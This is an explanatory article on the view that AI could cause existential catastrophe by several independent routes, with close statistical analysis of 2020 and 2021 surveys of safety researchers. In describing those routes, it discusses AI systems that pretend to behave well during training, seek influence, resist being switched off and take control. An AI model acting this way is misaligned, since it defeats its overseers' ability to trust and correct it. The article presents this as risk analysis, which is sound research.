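# Disjunctive AI existential risk: what expert surveys show, how the reasoning works and what it implies for priorities

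## What it means to call AI risk disjunctive

Disjunctive AI existential risk is the view that artificial intelligence could cause an existential catastrophe by any of several different routes. The name comes from logic, where a disjunction is a statement of the form "A or B", which is true if at least one of its parts is true. Many researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, hold some version of this view. It affects where to put effort because, if the routes are separate, completely solving one leaves the others open. On a rival view, an AI catastrophe would require a chain of events, so its probability is the probability that all of them happen.

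### Catastrophes, routes and shares

An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential or of its control over its future. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it more briefly as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, and *A polycrisis threat model for AI* (Bales, 2025) adopts his definition. Besides extinction, Ord's examples are an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation and a permanent, dystopian dictatorship, so billions of people could live through an existential catastrophe.

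It is less clear which catastrophes count as AI catastrophes. *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (Clarke, Carlier and Schuett, 2021), which polled safety researchers, included cases in which AI is only a necessary contributing factor, and cases in which humanity survives but uses AI so poorly that it falls permanently and drastically short of its potential. A reader pointed out that this technically covers a nuclear war in 2050 that a well-behaved AI would have prevented, had anyone built one by then. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett replied that they had meant to include such cases, but agreed that respondents may not have read the question that way.

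A route is a distinct causal way in which AI could lead to existential catastrophe, and a scenario is a route as worded in a survey question or published story. The number of routes depends partly on how one divides up the possibilities. Bales gives the example of disinformation, which one could split into the harm done on Monday and the harm done on Tuesday, though this would be neither natural nor useful. The division also affects probability estimates, because people tend to shift their estimates towards an equal split across the options listed. Psychologists call this partition dependence.

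Total risk is the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe by any route. The conditional share of a scenario is the probability that it was the cause, supposing that an AI catastrophe has happened. Suppose a researcher puts the total risk at 10%, made up of 5 percentage points for route A, 3 for route B and 2 for route C. Then:

conditional share of A = P(A causes the catastrophe) / P(AI catastrophe) = 0.05 / 0.10 = 50%

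B and C have shares of 30% and 20%. A colleague who puts the total risk at 1%, split in the same proportions, would report the same shares, so shares don't show how worried anyone is. A route's share can also rise when its risk hasn't. If engineers closed route A without changing the other two, the total risk would fall to 5% and B's share would double to 60%, although B would be no more likely than before.

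A group's average estimate can be spread evenly across several routes to AI catastrophe even if nobody in the group holds a disjunctive view. For example, if one researcher is certain that any catastrophe would come by route A, another is certain of route B and a third is certain of route C, their average is one third for each route, although each thinks only one route matters.

### Disjunctive and conjunctive models

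Write D for the disaster and C1, C2, C3 for conditions that might lead to it. In a conjunctive model several conditions must all hold:

D = C1 ∧ C2 ∧ C3 (∧ means "and")

In a disjunctive model any one of them is enough:

D = C1 ∨ C2 ∨ C3 (∨ means "or", and allows more than one to hold)

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* is a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement. It states that D is at most as probable as the least probable condition in the conjunctive model, and at least as probable as the most probable condition in the disjunctive model. For a conjunctive example, it cites the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, whose report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) multiplies the probabilities of six conditions. The first is that by 2070 it becomes possible and affordable to build systems that plan towards objectives and outperform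 the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy and persuasion. Its disjunctive example is a 2022 essay by the researcher Nate Soares.

Both forms are simplifications, and the entry adds a mixed case:

D = (C1 ∧ C2) ∨ C3

Suppose a company might build a powerful AI with goals nobody wanted, which would do lasting damage only if nobody managed to shut it down in time. Suppose also that a war fought with AI weapons might end civilisation, whether or not such an AI was ever built. The probability of catastrophe by at least one of these routes must be at least as high as the probability of a war that ends civilisation, but it may be higher or lower than the probability that a company builds the AI.

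If D is a disjunction, people avoid the disaster only when none of its conditions holds (¬D = ¬C1 ∧ ¬C2 ∧ ¬C3, where ¬ means "not"). They can avoid a conjunctive disaster by preventing any one of its conditions.

The routes in a disjunctive model can be statistically dependent, meaning that learning whether one has been taken changes the probability of another. For example, an arms race between two states could raise the chance of both a badly tested AI and a war, in which case news of the first would be evidence for the second.

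### The routes

Five routes recur in the literature. The first to be worked out in detail centres on a single AI system, and comes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014). In this scenario, as outlined in *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023), a system good enough at AI research improves its own design, the improved version is even better at this research, and its abilities grow faster than people can react. Almost any final goal would give such a system reason to gather resources and resist being switched off. Bostrom's example is a machine told to make paperclips, which turns the Earth into a paperclip factory. If people fail to stop the system, the result is a misaligned takeover, in which AI systems with goals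 people do not want gain control of the future.

In *What failure looks like*, Christiano (2019) thought that failure would probably look different, and described it in two parts. Part 1 starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that are easy to measure over short periods. It is easier to train a system to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime, and easier to increase wealth on paper than to increase people's real control over resources. For a while people notice the gap and correct the measures. Eventually the corrections become too complicated for human reasoning, and people leave them to systems trained in the same way. Meanwhile people do get richer, and there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano compared this to delegating all work to 100 billion employees, who together would be far more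 powerful than the humans who created them and could stop those humans from undoing the delegation.

Part 2 concerns systems that seek influence for their own ends. Training searches through many policies and keeps those that score well. A policy that seeks influence will score well too, since doing the job is a good way to gain influence, and a test for good behaviour mostly rewards the appearance of it. Such systems would make themselves useful until society depended on them so heavily that it could not recover if many failed together. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack might then set off the collapse. Christiano said he did not know how often training would produce such systems, but he also gave a reason for hope. Training changes successful policies little by little, so a system might already be roughly doing the right thing before it was sophisticated enough to gain from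 pretending.

War is a route on which humans do the killing, but AI makes the war possible or worse. Burden and colleagues mention the suggestion that AI-driven changes in sensors, cyberweapons and autonomous weapons could upset nuclear stability. For example, if better sensors let one state find another's hidden missiles, the second state can no longer count on retaliating, and both have a reason to strike early. This may happen even if the AI systems work exactly as their makers intended.

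Deliberate misuse also depends on human decisions. *Overview and analysis of transformative AI misuse* separates it from "accident risks" such as takeover by a misaligned system, but one of its examples of misuse is an extinction-level war waged with aligned AI, so this route can easily overlap with the previous one. According to *Scenarios and supporting arguments*, by the research group AI Impacts, terrorist groups can draw only on the tiny fraction of skilled people who share their aims, a limit that would weaken if money could buy skilled thinking for any purpose. AI Impacts judges that such considerations raise the chance of catastrophe, but not massively.

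Two more routes have recently become prominent. In an AI-enabled human takeover, a person or small group uses obedient AI to seize lasting power. In gradual disempowerment, people lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and the state, without a sudden seizure of power.

These descriptions overlap. Christiano expected the influence-seekers of part 2 to emerge in the world of part 1, and saw no clear line between a system that pursues a bad measure and one that no longer pursues it. In a comment on his essay, Carl Shulman complained that its phrasing misled readers into imagining a future without robot armies. On Shulman's reading, AI systems end up controlling military force that humans cannot overcome, however quietly the process began. Part 1 also resembles gradual disempowerment. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) instead makes the main distinction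 between "decisive" risks, such as an overt takeover, and "accumulative" ones, in which smaller, connected disruptions pass critical thresholds over time.

Bales's own model is even harder to fit into a list, because disinformation, cyberattacks, cheaper weapons and concentrated wealth worsen one another until their combined damage far exceeds the sum of their separate effects. A conditional share can be assigned only if someone could identify the scenario that caused the catastrophe, and in a catastrophe of this kind there might be no single one.

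### From one dominant story to several

Fear of machines taking over is much older than the field. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, trace it to the novelist Samuel Butler in 1863 and to Alan Turing, who warned in 1951 that intelligent machines might eventually take control. Yudkowsky and Bostrom made the first detailed argument, which was the standard one for some years after *Superintelligence*. Adamczewski (2019), in *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, identifies three features in it: the danger comes from how hard it is to give an AI the right goals, the AI's abilities jump suddenly, and existential catastrophe is therefore likely. The argument depends heavily on the sudden jump, because it lets one system outrun everybody else and rules out learning from mistakes.

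Some critics disputed the assumption of a sudden jump. Christiano argued that a slightly worse version usually precedes any new technology, especially when many people are trying to build it. Others doubted that advanced AI would be a single agent. Eric Drexler proposed that it might consist of many services, each doing a bounded task. In January 2019, Ngo's *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety* listed Drexler, Rohin Shah, Robin Hanson and Christiano as people who disputed one part or another of the founding thesis. Burden and colleagues think the case for danger from misaligned AI survived these criticisms reasonably well, because it turned out not to require a sudden jump and its other assumptions remained at least plausible.

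The word "disjunctive" entered the discussion in April 2016, when the researcher Kaj Sotala began a series of blog posts answering the complaint that arguments for AI risk depend on a long series of events all happening. On this view, the AI must escape confinement, then become powerful enough to take over, then do so without anyone noticing. Sotala replied in *Disjunctive AI risk scenarios* that there are several pathways, each sufficient on its own, so blocking one is not enough.

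Sotala listed four ways for AI to gain a decisive advantage. Hardware might advance faster than software, so that thousands or millions of copies of the first generally intelligent program could run at once. Machines might design faster machines, which then design even faster ones. An AI might design a more intelligent AI. Or society might gradually automate its work because automation is cheaper, until AI controlled large parts of society. Sotala stressed that these could combine. A later post in the series, *AI risk model* (2016), dropped the assumption of a single AI and observed that the more projects there are, the more likely it is that at least one fails to contain its system.

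All four of Sotala's pathways end with AI systems in charge, so his disjunction at first covered only misaligned takeover. A commenter on his link post for the series described a computer that helps a terrorist design a virus capable of wiping out humanity, which would require no general intelligence, goals or ability to improve itself. Sotala agreed that the series should cover such cases. Another commenter objected that the scenarios were "highly conjunctive", since an AI on its first escape attempt would have to avoid every ordinary software fault, from crashes to corrupted databases. Sotala replied by asking whether there would only ever be one AI that might try. He developed the approach in a 2018 chapter. *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* describes a concern the chapter added, that focusing on one detailed scenario invites justified criticism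 of its details.

By 2019 the list had widened beyond takeover by AI. Adamczewski counted misuse, war between great powers and the erosion of human values through competition among the newer arguments. Christiano published his two-part story that March, and Wei Dai wrote in the first reply that AI risk is "disjunctive enough" that a single story, even a broad one, might not capture most of the probability. He suggested other possibilities, including AI-powered propaganda that leaves people effectively insane. Dai compiled *The main sources of AI risk* the same year, partly to repeat this point, though he conceded that some items were causes or subcategories of others. In 2021, Clarke and colleagues wrote that almost every scenario except the one they labelled "Superintelligence" had become salient only in the previous four years or so.

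Finding a second danger does not refute the first, so this history does not show that the old argument was weak, although a sceptic could ask why people looked for new ones if it was sound. Adamczewski's reservations are harder to dismiss. He found that the newer arguments had generally been developed in less detail than the old one, and that misuse, war and value erosion would rarely be existential in scale. Another way for AI to do harm adds an existential route only if it can really end in permanent loss.

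### Intent alignment, societal alignment and governance

Safety work can block different routes depending on its aim. An AI system has intent alignment when it tries to do what its operator wants, a definition that goes back to Christiano's *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018). It has societal alignment when it acts in line with the interests and agreed values of society, not only those of its operator. Governance consists of the laws, institutions, agreements and company rules that shape how people build and use AI.

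If a country has handed its police, surveillance cameras and much of its army to AI systems, its president could order them to arrest the opposition and cancel the election. Systems aligned with his intent would understand the order and carry it out, whereas human officers might refuse, leak the plan or go home. Intent alignment would have succeeded completely, but the country would have lost its ability to choose its rulers. Societally aligned systems would refuse the order. Governance could also have helped earlier, for instance through a law that barred any single office from commanding all the systems and let a court suspend them.

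Cases like this lead some writers to distrust intent alignment as a goal. *Intent alignment without moral alignment* warns that obedient AI could let its operators set the world's values indefinitely, and calls for a governance solution because technical and moral work is not keeping pace. *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, and x-risk is existential risk) goes further, claiming that solving intent alignment first may increase the danger. It proposes aligning systems with values a society has chosen democratically.

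That proposal requires deciding whose values count when people disagree. Yudkowsky faced the same problem in an earlier scheme, in which AI would do what people would want if they were better informed, wherever those wishes agree. Burden and colleagues note that he left open how much agreement this requires.

Christiano presented both parts of his 2019 story as what happens if people fail to solve intent alignment, and did not claim that solving it would remove every danger. In his reply to Dai, he called several of the extra scenarios, including the propaganda, separate problems and suggested that intent-aligned systems might help people deal with them. Dai was not persuaded that the propaganda was separate, because it looked to him like an extreme case of part 1. Even where intent-aligned systems could help, their operators have to ask for that help, and the president in the example has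 no reason to ask.

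## The 2020 survey of which scenario safety researchers expect

In August 2020, Clarke and colleagues asked AI safety and governance researchers to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to estimate how likely each of several scenarios was to have been responsible. The researchers' average estimates were almost equal across the named scenarios. Clarke and colleagues' main finding, however, was that researchers disagreed considerably about which scenarios were likely and had little confidence in their own estimates. The near-equal averages therefore may not mean that each researcher expected several routes.

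### The question and the options

The survey went to 135 people, and 75 (56%) replied. Some worked independently, and others at organisations such as the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the later name of Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute) and the funder Open Philanthropy. Many of the newer scenarios existed only as blog posts, and analysing a scenario properly takes a lot of time. Clarke and colleagues hoped that knowing which ones leading researchers found plausible would help people decide which to analyse first.

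They offered five named scenarios and a sixth option, "other scenarios". In shortened form, the descriptions were:

- "Superintelligence": a single hostile AI system quickly becomes capable of dominating the world.
- Part 2 of "What failure looks like": several influence-seeking AI systems fail catastrophically, and humans die out or permanently lose all influence over the future.
- Part 1 of "What failure looks like": AI systems pursue easily measured goals, and humans permanently lose some influence over the future. This excludes cases where either of the scenarios above also occurs.
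- War: humans fight a war that AI has made worse, and the catastrophe would not have happened without AI. The immediate cause is deliberate human action, such as the use of nuclear weapons.
- Misuse: one or more people or groups intentionally use AI in a way that causes the catastrophe. This excludes misuse in a war that would not have occurred without AI.

The exclusions prevent some double counting. If AI leads two states into a war and one of them releases a virus that its AI systems designed, the case counts as war, not misuse. But the exclusions don't cover every overlap. Christiano suggested that a war might set off the collapse in part 2, and the survey had no rule for whether to count this as war or part 2. Two respondents who expected exactly the same events could therefore give different answers and appear to disagree about the future. Clarke later acknowledged that the scenarios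 overlapped, and the authors described the results as signposts to what people find plausible.

The survey's definition of an AI catastrophe was broad enough, if read literally, to include a nuclear war that a well-behaved AI would have prevented. That case doesn't fit the war scenario, which requires AI to have contributed to the war. A respondent who read the definition literally would have had to put the case under "other scenarios", and might have given that option a higher share than someone who read it more narrowly. The authors' best guess was that most respondents did not have such cases in mind.

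Clarke and colleagues also decided that naming the first scenario after Bostrom's book had probably been a mistake. The book describes many scenarios, although they thought most readers remember this one. They said they would do many things differently if they ran the survey again. They still believed their main findings held up, but advised readers to treat them cautiously, as one piece of evidence among many.

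### The averages

The median answer for each named scenario was between 10% and 12.5%, and the median for "other scenarios" was 20%. The means were higher, at 15% to 18% for the named scenarios and 25% for "other scenarios". A preprint of the full paper gives means of 16% for both "Superintelligence" and part 2, 18% for part 1, and 26% for war and misuse together.

These means add up to about 100%, as they should, with a small difference from rounding. The medians add up to between 70% and 82.5%. This is not a mistake, because the median is the middle answer when all the answers to one question are put in order, and the middle answers to six questions need not come from the same person. Suppose three researchers divide their probability over routes A, B and C:

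| | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher 1 | 80% | 10% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 2 | 10% | 80% | 10% | 100% |
| Researcher 3 | 10% | 10% | 80% | 100% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 100% |
| Median | 10% | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Each route has one strong supporter, who raises the mean but not the median. Medians below means, as in the survey, suggest that a minority of respondents gave a scenario a much higher probability than the rest did.

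Adding medians also gives the wrong answer for groups of scenarios. The first three scenarios on the list are all forms of misaligned takeover, and their separate medians add up to between 30% and 37.5%. But when Clarke and colleagues added up each respondent's answers for the three and took the median of the totals, they got 50%. So the middle respondent thought a catastrophe was as likely to come from misaligned takeover as from everything else together. The true share for takeover may be somewhat higher, because at least a few respondents described "other" scenarios that were variations on these three.

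The differences among the named scenarios are too small to rank them. The answers for "Superintelligence" differed from their mean by 13 percentage points on average. With 75 respondents, the standard error is at least 13/√75 ≈ 1.5 points, so a gap of two or three points between two scenarios could easily be due to chance.

"Other scenarios" had the highest average, but it covers multiple scenarios. According to Clarke and colleagues, most of the scenarios respondents described under this option had no public write-up, and the rest had received less detailed study than the five on the list. At least half of those who rated this option therefore gave 20% or more to scenarios about which little or nothing had been published.

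Of the respondents, 69% said they had lowered their estimate for the "Superintelligence" scenario since their first year in the field. They may have come to doubt that an AI's abilities would jump suddenly, but Clarke and colleagues pointed out that they might also have come to think another catastrophe was more likely to happen first. A researcher who still believed every step of Bostrom's argument would have reason to lower the estimate if they had since come to expect a catastrophic war in the 2030s. The figure also depends on how well respondents remember their earlier views.

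### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

An even average doesn't show whether each person's own answers were even. To help readers judge how far apart the respondents were, Clarke and colleagues described an extreme case. Imagine six camps of equal size, each of which gives 100% to one option and 0% to the others. For any given scenario, one sixth of the people answer 100% and five sixths answer 0%, so the mean is 16.7%. The supporters are 83.3 points away from this mean and everybody else is 16.7 points away. The mean absolute deviation, which is the average distance from the mean, is then:

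(1/6) × 83.3 + (5/6) × 16.7 ≈ 28 percentage points

In the survey, it was between 9 and 18 points, depending on the option, so the respondents differed a good deal, but much less than if each had been certain of a single scenario.

At most 4% of respondents, or about three of the 75, spread their probability evenly across the six options. An even spread would give each option 16.7%, but 96% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least one scenario. The share who gave 10% or less was 89% for at least two scenarios and 64% for at least three. In addition, 77% gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, and 51% did so for at least two.

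Every scenario also had at least one respondent who gave it 70% or more. These must have been different people, because each person's answers had to total 100%, so at least five respondents had a clear favourite. This doesn't show how common such respondents were, though the quartiles help a little. For "Superintelligence", a quarter of the answers were at 5% or below and a quarter were at 20% or above, so the interquartile range, which covers the middle half of the answers, was 15 points. Across all the options, it ran from 15 to 31 points.

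The table below compares these figures with those of four imaginary groups. In each group, equal numbers of respondents favour each of the six options, so every option has the same mean.

| Group | Mean | Median | Interquartile range | Mean absolute deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives each option 16.7% | 16.7% | 16.7% | 0 points | 0 points |
| Each person gives one option 100% | 16.7% | 0% | 0 points | 28 points |
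| Each person gives one option 50% and the rest 10% each | 16.7% | 10% | 0 points | 11 points |
| Each person gives two options 30% each and the rest 10% each | 16.7% | 10% | 20 points | 9 points |
| Respondents to Clarke and colleagues | 15–25% | 10–20% | 15–31 points | 9–18 points |

The fourth group resembles the respondents most closely. If everyone had just one favourite and the favourites were evenly spread, only a sixth of the group would give any particular option a high number. The interquartile range leaves out the top quarter of answers, so it would exclude these and be zero. A range of 15 points or more suggests that more people than that took each option fairly seriously. The group was still a mixture, as the 70% answers show that some people were nearly certain.

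The medians lead to a similar conclusion. A median of at least 10% for every option means that at least half the people who rated an option gave it 10% or more. If everyone rated all six, respondents gave 10% or more to at least three options on average (6 × 1/2 = 3). This is consistent with 64% of respondents giving 10% or less to at least three scenarios, because they still had at least 70% to divide among the remaining options. Someone who answered 25%, 25%, 20%, 10%, 10% and 10% would be among the 64% but would still expect several routes. The other 36% gave more than 10% to at least three of the named scenarios.

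These figures support a modest version of the claim that safety researchers expect several routes. On average, a respondent considered about three or more of the six options serious possibilities, but usually thought some much more likely than others. The scenarios were rated about equally likely only in the group's average, so the figures don't support the stronger claim that each researcher sees them that way.

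Even a person who spreads their probability over several routes may not have a disjunctive view of the risk. A researcher might be unsure whether AI will improve suddenly or gradually. She thinks that a sudden jump would make a single hostile system the only real danger, and that gradual progress would make war the only one. If she considers the two possibilities equally likely and equally dangerous, she will give each scenario a share of 50%. Yet she believes that only one route will be open, so blocking it would be enough. A second researcher, who thinks that both routes will be open at once, might give the same answer. The survey can't distinguish between them, because respondents judged which scenario had caused a catastrophe, not what would have happened if someone had prevented that scenario.

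Respondents had low confidence in their estimates, with a median answer of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. The label for 0 was "completely uncertain, I selected my answers randomly", and the label for 6 compared the estimates to the probabilities for a fair die. Someone can spread probability evenly and still be confident, as when they are completely sure that each face of a die has a probability of one sixth. Most respondents had spread their probability out but weren't sure that they had spread it correctly.

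After Clarke and colleagues published the results, a reader asked whether people who rated one scenario highly also tended to rate another highly. Clarke replied that there were only weak correlations between some scenarios. These correlations are between people's opinions, so they don't show that the scenarios themselves are statistically independent. Everybody might agree that an arms race would make both war and misaligned takeover more likely, and their answers could still be uncorrelated. Also, when people divide 100% between six options, a higher number for one leaves less for the others, so the correlations between pairs would average about −0.2 if the answers to each option varied equally.

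### How the list may have shaped the answers

An equal split over six options gives 16.7% to each, and the means for the five named scenarios were between 15% and 18%. An equal split also gives the three takeover scenarios a combined 50%, which was the median in the survey. The even average may therefore reflect the list of options more than what researchers believe. Psychologists have studied two effects that could produce this.

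The first is the subject of *Support Theory*, which Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994. In their theory, people assign probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description has some amount of support, which is roughly the strength of the evidence that a person can bring to mind for it. If someone has to decide between A and B, the probability they give to A is:

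P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

where s(A) is the support for A. Support usually grows when a description mentions the different ways in which the event could happen, and grows again when people judge each of those ways separately. For example:

s(homicide) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance or by a stranger) ≤ s(homicide by an acquaintance) + s(homicide by a stranger)

In one experiment, people estimated that 58% of deaths in the United States were from natural causes. Other participants judged the parts of that category separately and gave 22% to heart attacks, 18% to cancer and 33% to other natural causes, a total of 73%. Participants may have taken the mention of a particular cause as a hint that it was common. To rule this out, Tversky and Koehler asked people to take the last digit of their own telephone number and estimate the percentage of couples with that many children. The estimates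 for the different digits still added up to more than 100%, even though nobody could mistake such a digit for a hint.

Experts show the effect too. Tversky and Koehler found it among Stanford doctors judging a hypothetical emergency patient, and *Forecasting Trial Outcomes* reports that lawyers also gave higher probabilities to possibilities described in more detail.

The survey split misaligned takeover into three scenarios but listed war and misuse as one each. Suppose a researcher's support for "AI systems take over" is 4 when it is a single option, and their support for war, misuse and "other" is 2 each. Takeover's share is then 4/10 = 40%. If the list splits takeover into three scenarios with a support of 2 each, its total support rises to 6 and its share to 6/12 = 50%, although the researcher has learned nothing new about AI.

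By contrast, respondents to the 2020 survey probably underestimated "other scenarios", because the survey did not spell out which routes this option covered. *Medicine in words and numbers* describes a test in which participants estimated the probabilities of different diagnoses for a patient. Some saw a short list of two named diagnoses and "other", while the rest saw a long list that broke "other" down into particular diseases. The estimates added up to more than 100% in both versions, but the excess was significantly larger with the long list. A similar effect in the 2020 survey would make it more striking that "other" still received the largest share.

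The second effect is partition dependence. Craig Fox and Robert Clemen, in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), suggest that people start by giving every option the same probability, then adjust too little for what they know about each one. Across five studies, they found the effect for both discrete events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it. Fox and Clemen concluded that earlier explanations, including the idea that an option seems likelier because the list brings it to mind, couldn't fully account for the effect.

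A more recent experiment gives an idea of its size. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 American participants to repeat four studies by Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich (2003). Half answered questions whose wording suggested two possibilities, such as how likely it was that Sunday would be hotter than every other day next week. The other half answered questions about the same events, worded to suggest a longer list, such as how likely it was that the hottest day of the week would be Sunday. The median answers were about 24% for the first wording and 15%, close to one in seven, for the second.

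One possible explanation is that the second wording just makes people give lower numbers. A question about whether the warmest day would fall on a weekday tested this. The longer list should raise the estimate in this case, because five of the seven days are weekdays, and the median did rise from 60% to 71%.

The wording still affected participants when they had some relevant information. In one question, they read that a company would offer jobs to 10 of its 100 applicants, then saw part of a recommendation letter for one of them. Their median estimate of that applicant's chance of an offer was 70% with the first kind of wording and 50% with the second. However, most effects were smaller than in 2003, and two tests found none. One asked about share prices. In the other, the wording made no significant difference to whether participants chose a sure $10 or a possible $50 that depended on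 a share price. Ding and Feldman called the replication mostly successful, but concluded that the effect depended more on context than they had expected.

The 2020 respondents may have been less affected than these participants. Clarke and colleagues told them not to give an estimate for any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour, and since knowledge weakens partition dependence, this should have removed some of the least reliable answers. But an hour is not long, and even researchers who have spent years on a scenario have never been able to check their forecasts against the outcome, as weather forecasters can. The median confidence of 2 out of 6 suggests that many respondents didn't think they knew much. The rule may also have introduced a bias, since people who have spent more than an hour on a scenario may be those who already found it plausible.

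The uneven individual answers are better evidence, and they make it possible to estimate how strong the effect could have been. A simple way of writing down Fox and Clemen's idea is:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w × (1/M)

Here M is the number of options and w, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull towards an equal split. At w = 0 people report what they believe, and at w = 1 they ignore their beliefs and divide everything equally. *The Autocorrelated Bayesian Sampler* derives a similar pull from a model in which people imagine examples of each outcome and combine them with a starting assumption that the outcomes are equally likely. The pull is stronger when they have fewer examples.

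With six options, anyone with a w above 0.3 would give every option more than 5%, even one they believed impossible, because 0.3 × 16.7% = 5%. But 77% of respondents gave 5% or less to at least one scenario, so if the formula is right, each of them had a w of at most 0.3. By the same reasoning, w was at most 0.6 for the 96% who gave 10% or less to at least one scenario.

A pull of this strength would be too weak to make very uneven beliefs look even in the survey averages. Reversing the formula with w = 0.3, a reported mean of 15% corresponds to an average belief of about 14%, 18% to about 19%, and the 25% for "other scenarios" to about 29%, so the named scenarios remain close together. With w = 0.6, the beliefs would be further apart, at 12.5%, 20% and 37.5%, but no single scenario would dominate.

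The way the list was divided is harder to dismiss. Take a researcher who believes that misaligned takeover has a share of 50%, with w = 0.3. Three of the six options are takeover scenarios, so an equal split also gives takeover 50%, and the researcher answers 50%. If takeover were one option out of four, the answer would be 0.7 × 50% + 0.3 × 25% = 42.5%. Support theory also predicts a drop, but for a different reason, since people would no longer be thinking about three separate ways for AI systems to take over. A future survey could measure both effects by giving half its respondents the short list and half the long one. Until then, it seems reasonable to trust the finding that researchers didn't agree on one dominant scenario more than the exact share of any scenario or group.

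### The unpublished full paper

In June 2021, Clarke and colleagues published a shortened version of their results. They offered the full version to anyone who gave a good reason for wanting it and said they might publish it later, but it does not seem to have appeared. The most detailed public account is *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks*, by the blogger Scott Alexander. His account is second-hand, and he took some of the figures from graphs he found hard to read.

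According to Alexander, the survey's respondents also estimated how likely an AI catastrophe was. The median estimate was about 10% overall and about 5% for the next 50 years. It rose to about 25% assuming nobody made a directed effort to prevent one. Individual estimates ranged from 0.1% to 100%.

Alexander concluded that even people who work on aligning AI mostly give a low probability, about 10%, to human extinction from unaligned AI. This doesn't quite follow from the numbers, because the 10% is an estimate of the total risk of an AI catastrophe, which the survey defined much more broadly than extinction from unaligned AI. The median respondent also gave only half of the conditional probability to the three scenarios about misaligned AI systems.

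The wide range of risk estimates affects how to read the average shares, because averaging gives a researcher who thinks a catastrophe is certain the same weight as one who considers it a remote possibility. Suppose one researcher puts the total risk at 40% and attributes 90% of it to misaligned takeover and 10% to war. Another puts the total risk at 1% and attributes 10% of it to takeover and 90% to war. Each scenario's average share is 50%. But the average probability of takeover is about 18% (the mean of 36% and 0.1%), about seven times the average for war, which is about 2.5% (the mean of 4% and 0.9%). Something similar may be true of the survey's respondents if those who were most worried about AI in general also tended to worry about the same scenario.

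Alexander also reported that respondents tended slightly to worry more about dangers related to their own work. Those in government and policy gave more weight to war and misuse, while those in technical fields gave more weight to the failure to solve hard optimisation problems. He estimated the difference at about 10% versus 15%. People may overestimate the dangers they think about every day, or they may choose to work on what they already consider most dangerous. In either case, if Clarke and colleagues had surveyed more policy researchers, the average shares for war and misuse would probably have been a little higher.

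Alexander was surprised that war and misuse did not come out well ahead. He reasoned that even if the more speculative arguments about superintelligence are completely correct, people might use AI to destroy the world before anyone builds a superintelligence. One possible answer is that wars and terrorist attacks may well come first but, as Adamczewski suspected, will rarely do enough damage to end humanity's prospects permanently. A respondent who held this view could expect an AI-related war within decades and still think such wars would account for a small share of existential catastrophes. The published figures don't include individual answers or the reasons for them, so it is unclear how many respondents reasoned this way.

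## Later surveys and interviews of people who work on AI safety

Nobody seems to have repeated the question that Clarke and colleagues asked in 2020, when the routes received roughly equal shares of the probability on average. Later surveys and interviews covered other questions, including how often AI systems might fail to do what people want and which dangers deserve more resources. The answers suggest that many people in the field take more than one route seriously, but don't show how they would now divide the probability among the routes.

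### Bensinger's survey on failures of alignment

In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) sent two questions to about 117 people who worked on long-term risks from AI, and 44 replied. They worked at MIRI, OpenAI, the Future of Humanity Institute, Open Philanthropy and elsewhere. Both questions, reproduced in AI Impacts' *AI Risk Surveys* (2023), asked for the probability that "the overall value of the future" would be "drastically less than it could have been". The first gave the cause as "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research", and the second as "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended".

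The median answers were 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

For the first question, Bensinger asked respondents to compare our future with that of a similar world that had put a huge effort into technical research. His example was ten thousand top researchers working together for the equivalent of 200 years before anyone built an artificial general intelligence. The second question is roughly about failures of intent alignment, so it excludes cases such as a dictator whose AI systems obey him.

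Adding the two answers would count many catastrophes twice. Suppose a company deploys a system that seizes power against the company's wishes, and more research would have prevented this. The case belongs under both questions. For someone who answered 20% and 30%, the probability that at least one of the two descriptions comes true is:

P(first or second) = 20% + 30% − P(both)

P(both) can't be more than 20%, so the result lies between 30% and 50%.

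Some respondents explained in comments which cases they counted under only one of the two questions. One answered 20% and 90%, explaining that technical research was necessary but nowhere near sufficient. Another answered 26% and 66%, reasoning that developers might apply a solution badly or not at all, that safe systems might always lose out to more capable ones, or that the problem might have no solution. A third answered 10% and 5%, because a massive research effort might also prevent some failures of coordination, such as a nuclear war.

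The median of 30% is therefore an estimate of how likely intent alignment is to fail disastrously for any reason. The estimate is rough because respondents read the question differently. One answered 50% but would have said about 15% on a narrower reading that excluded futures where nobody ever builds sufficiently advanced AI. Another answered 56% but would have said 38% on a literal reading, since the people deploying AI may want things that are bad for the world, in which case disobedience could be an improvement.

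"Drastically less" was also open to interpretation. Bensinger would have included a loss of 10% of the future's value, whereas Ord reserves "existential catastrophe" for the loss of most of humanity's potential.

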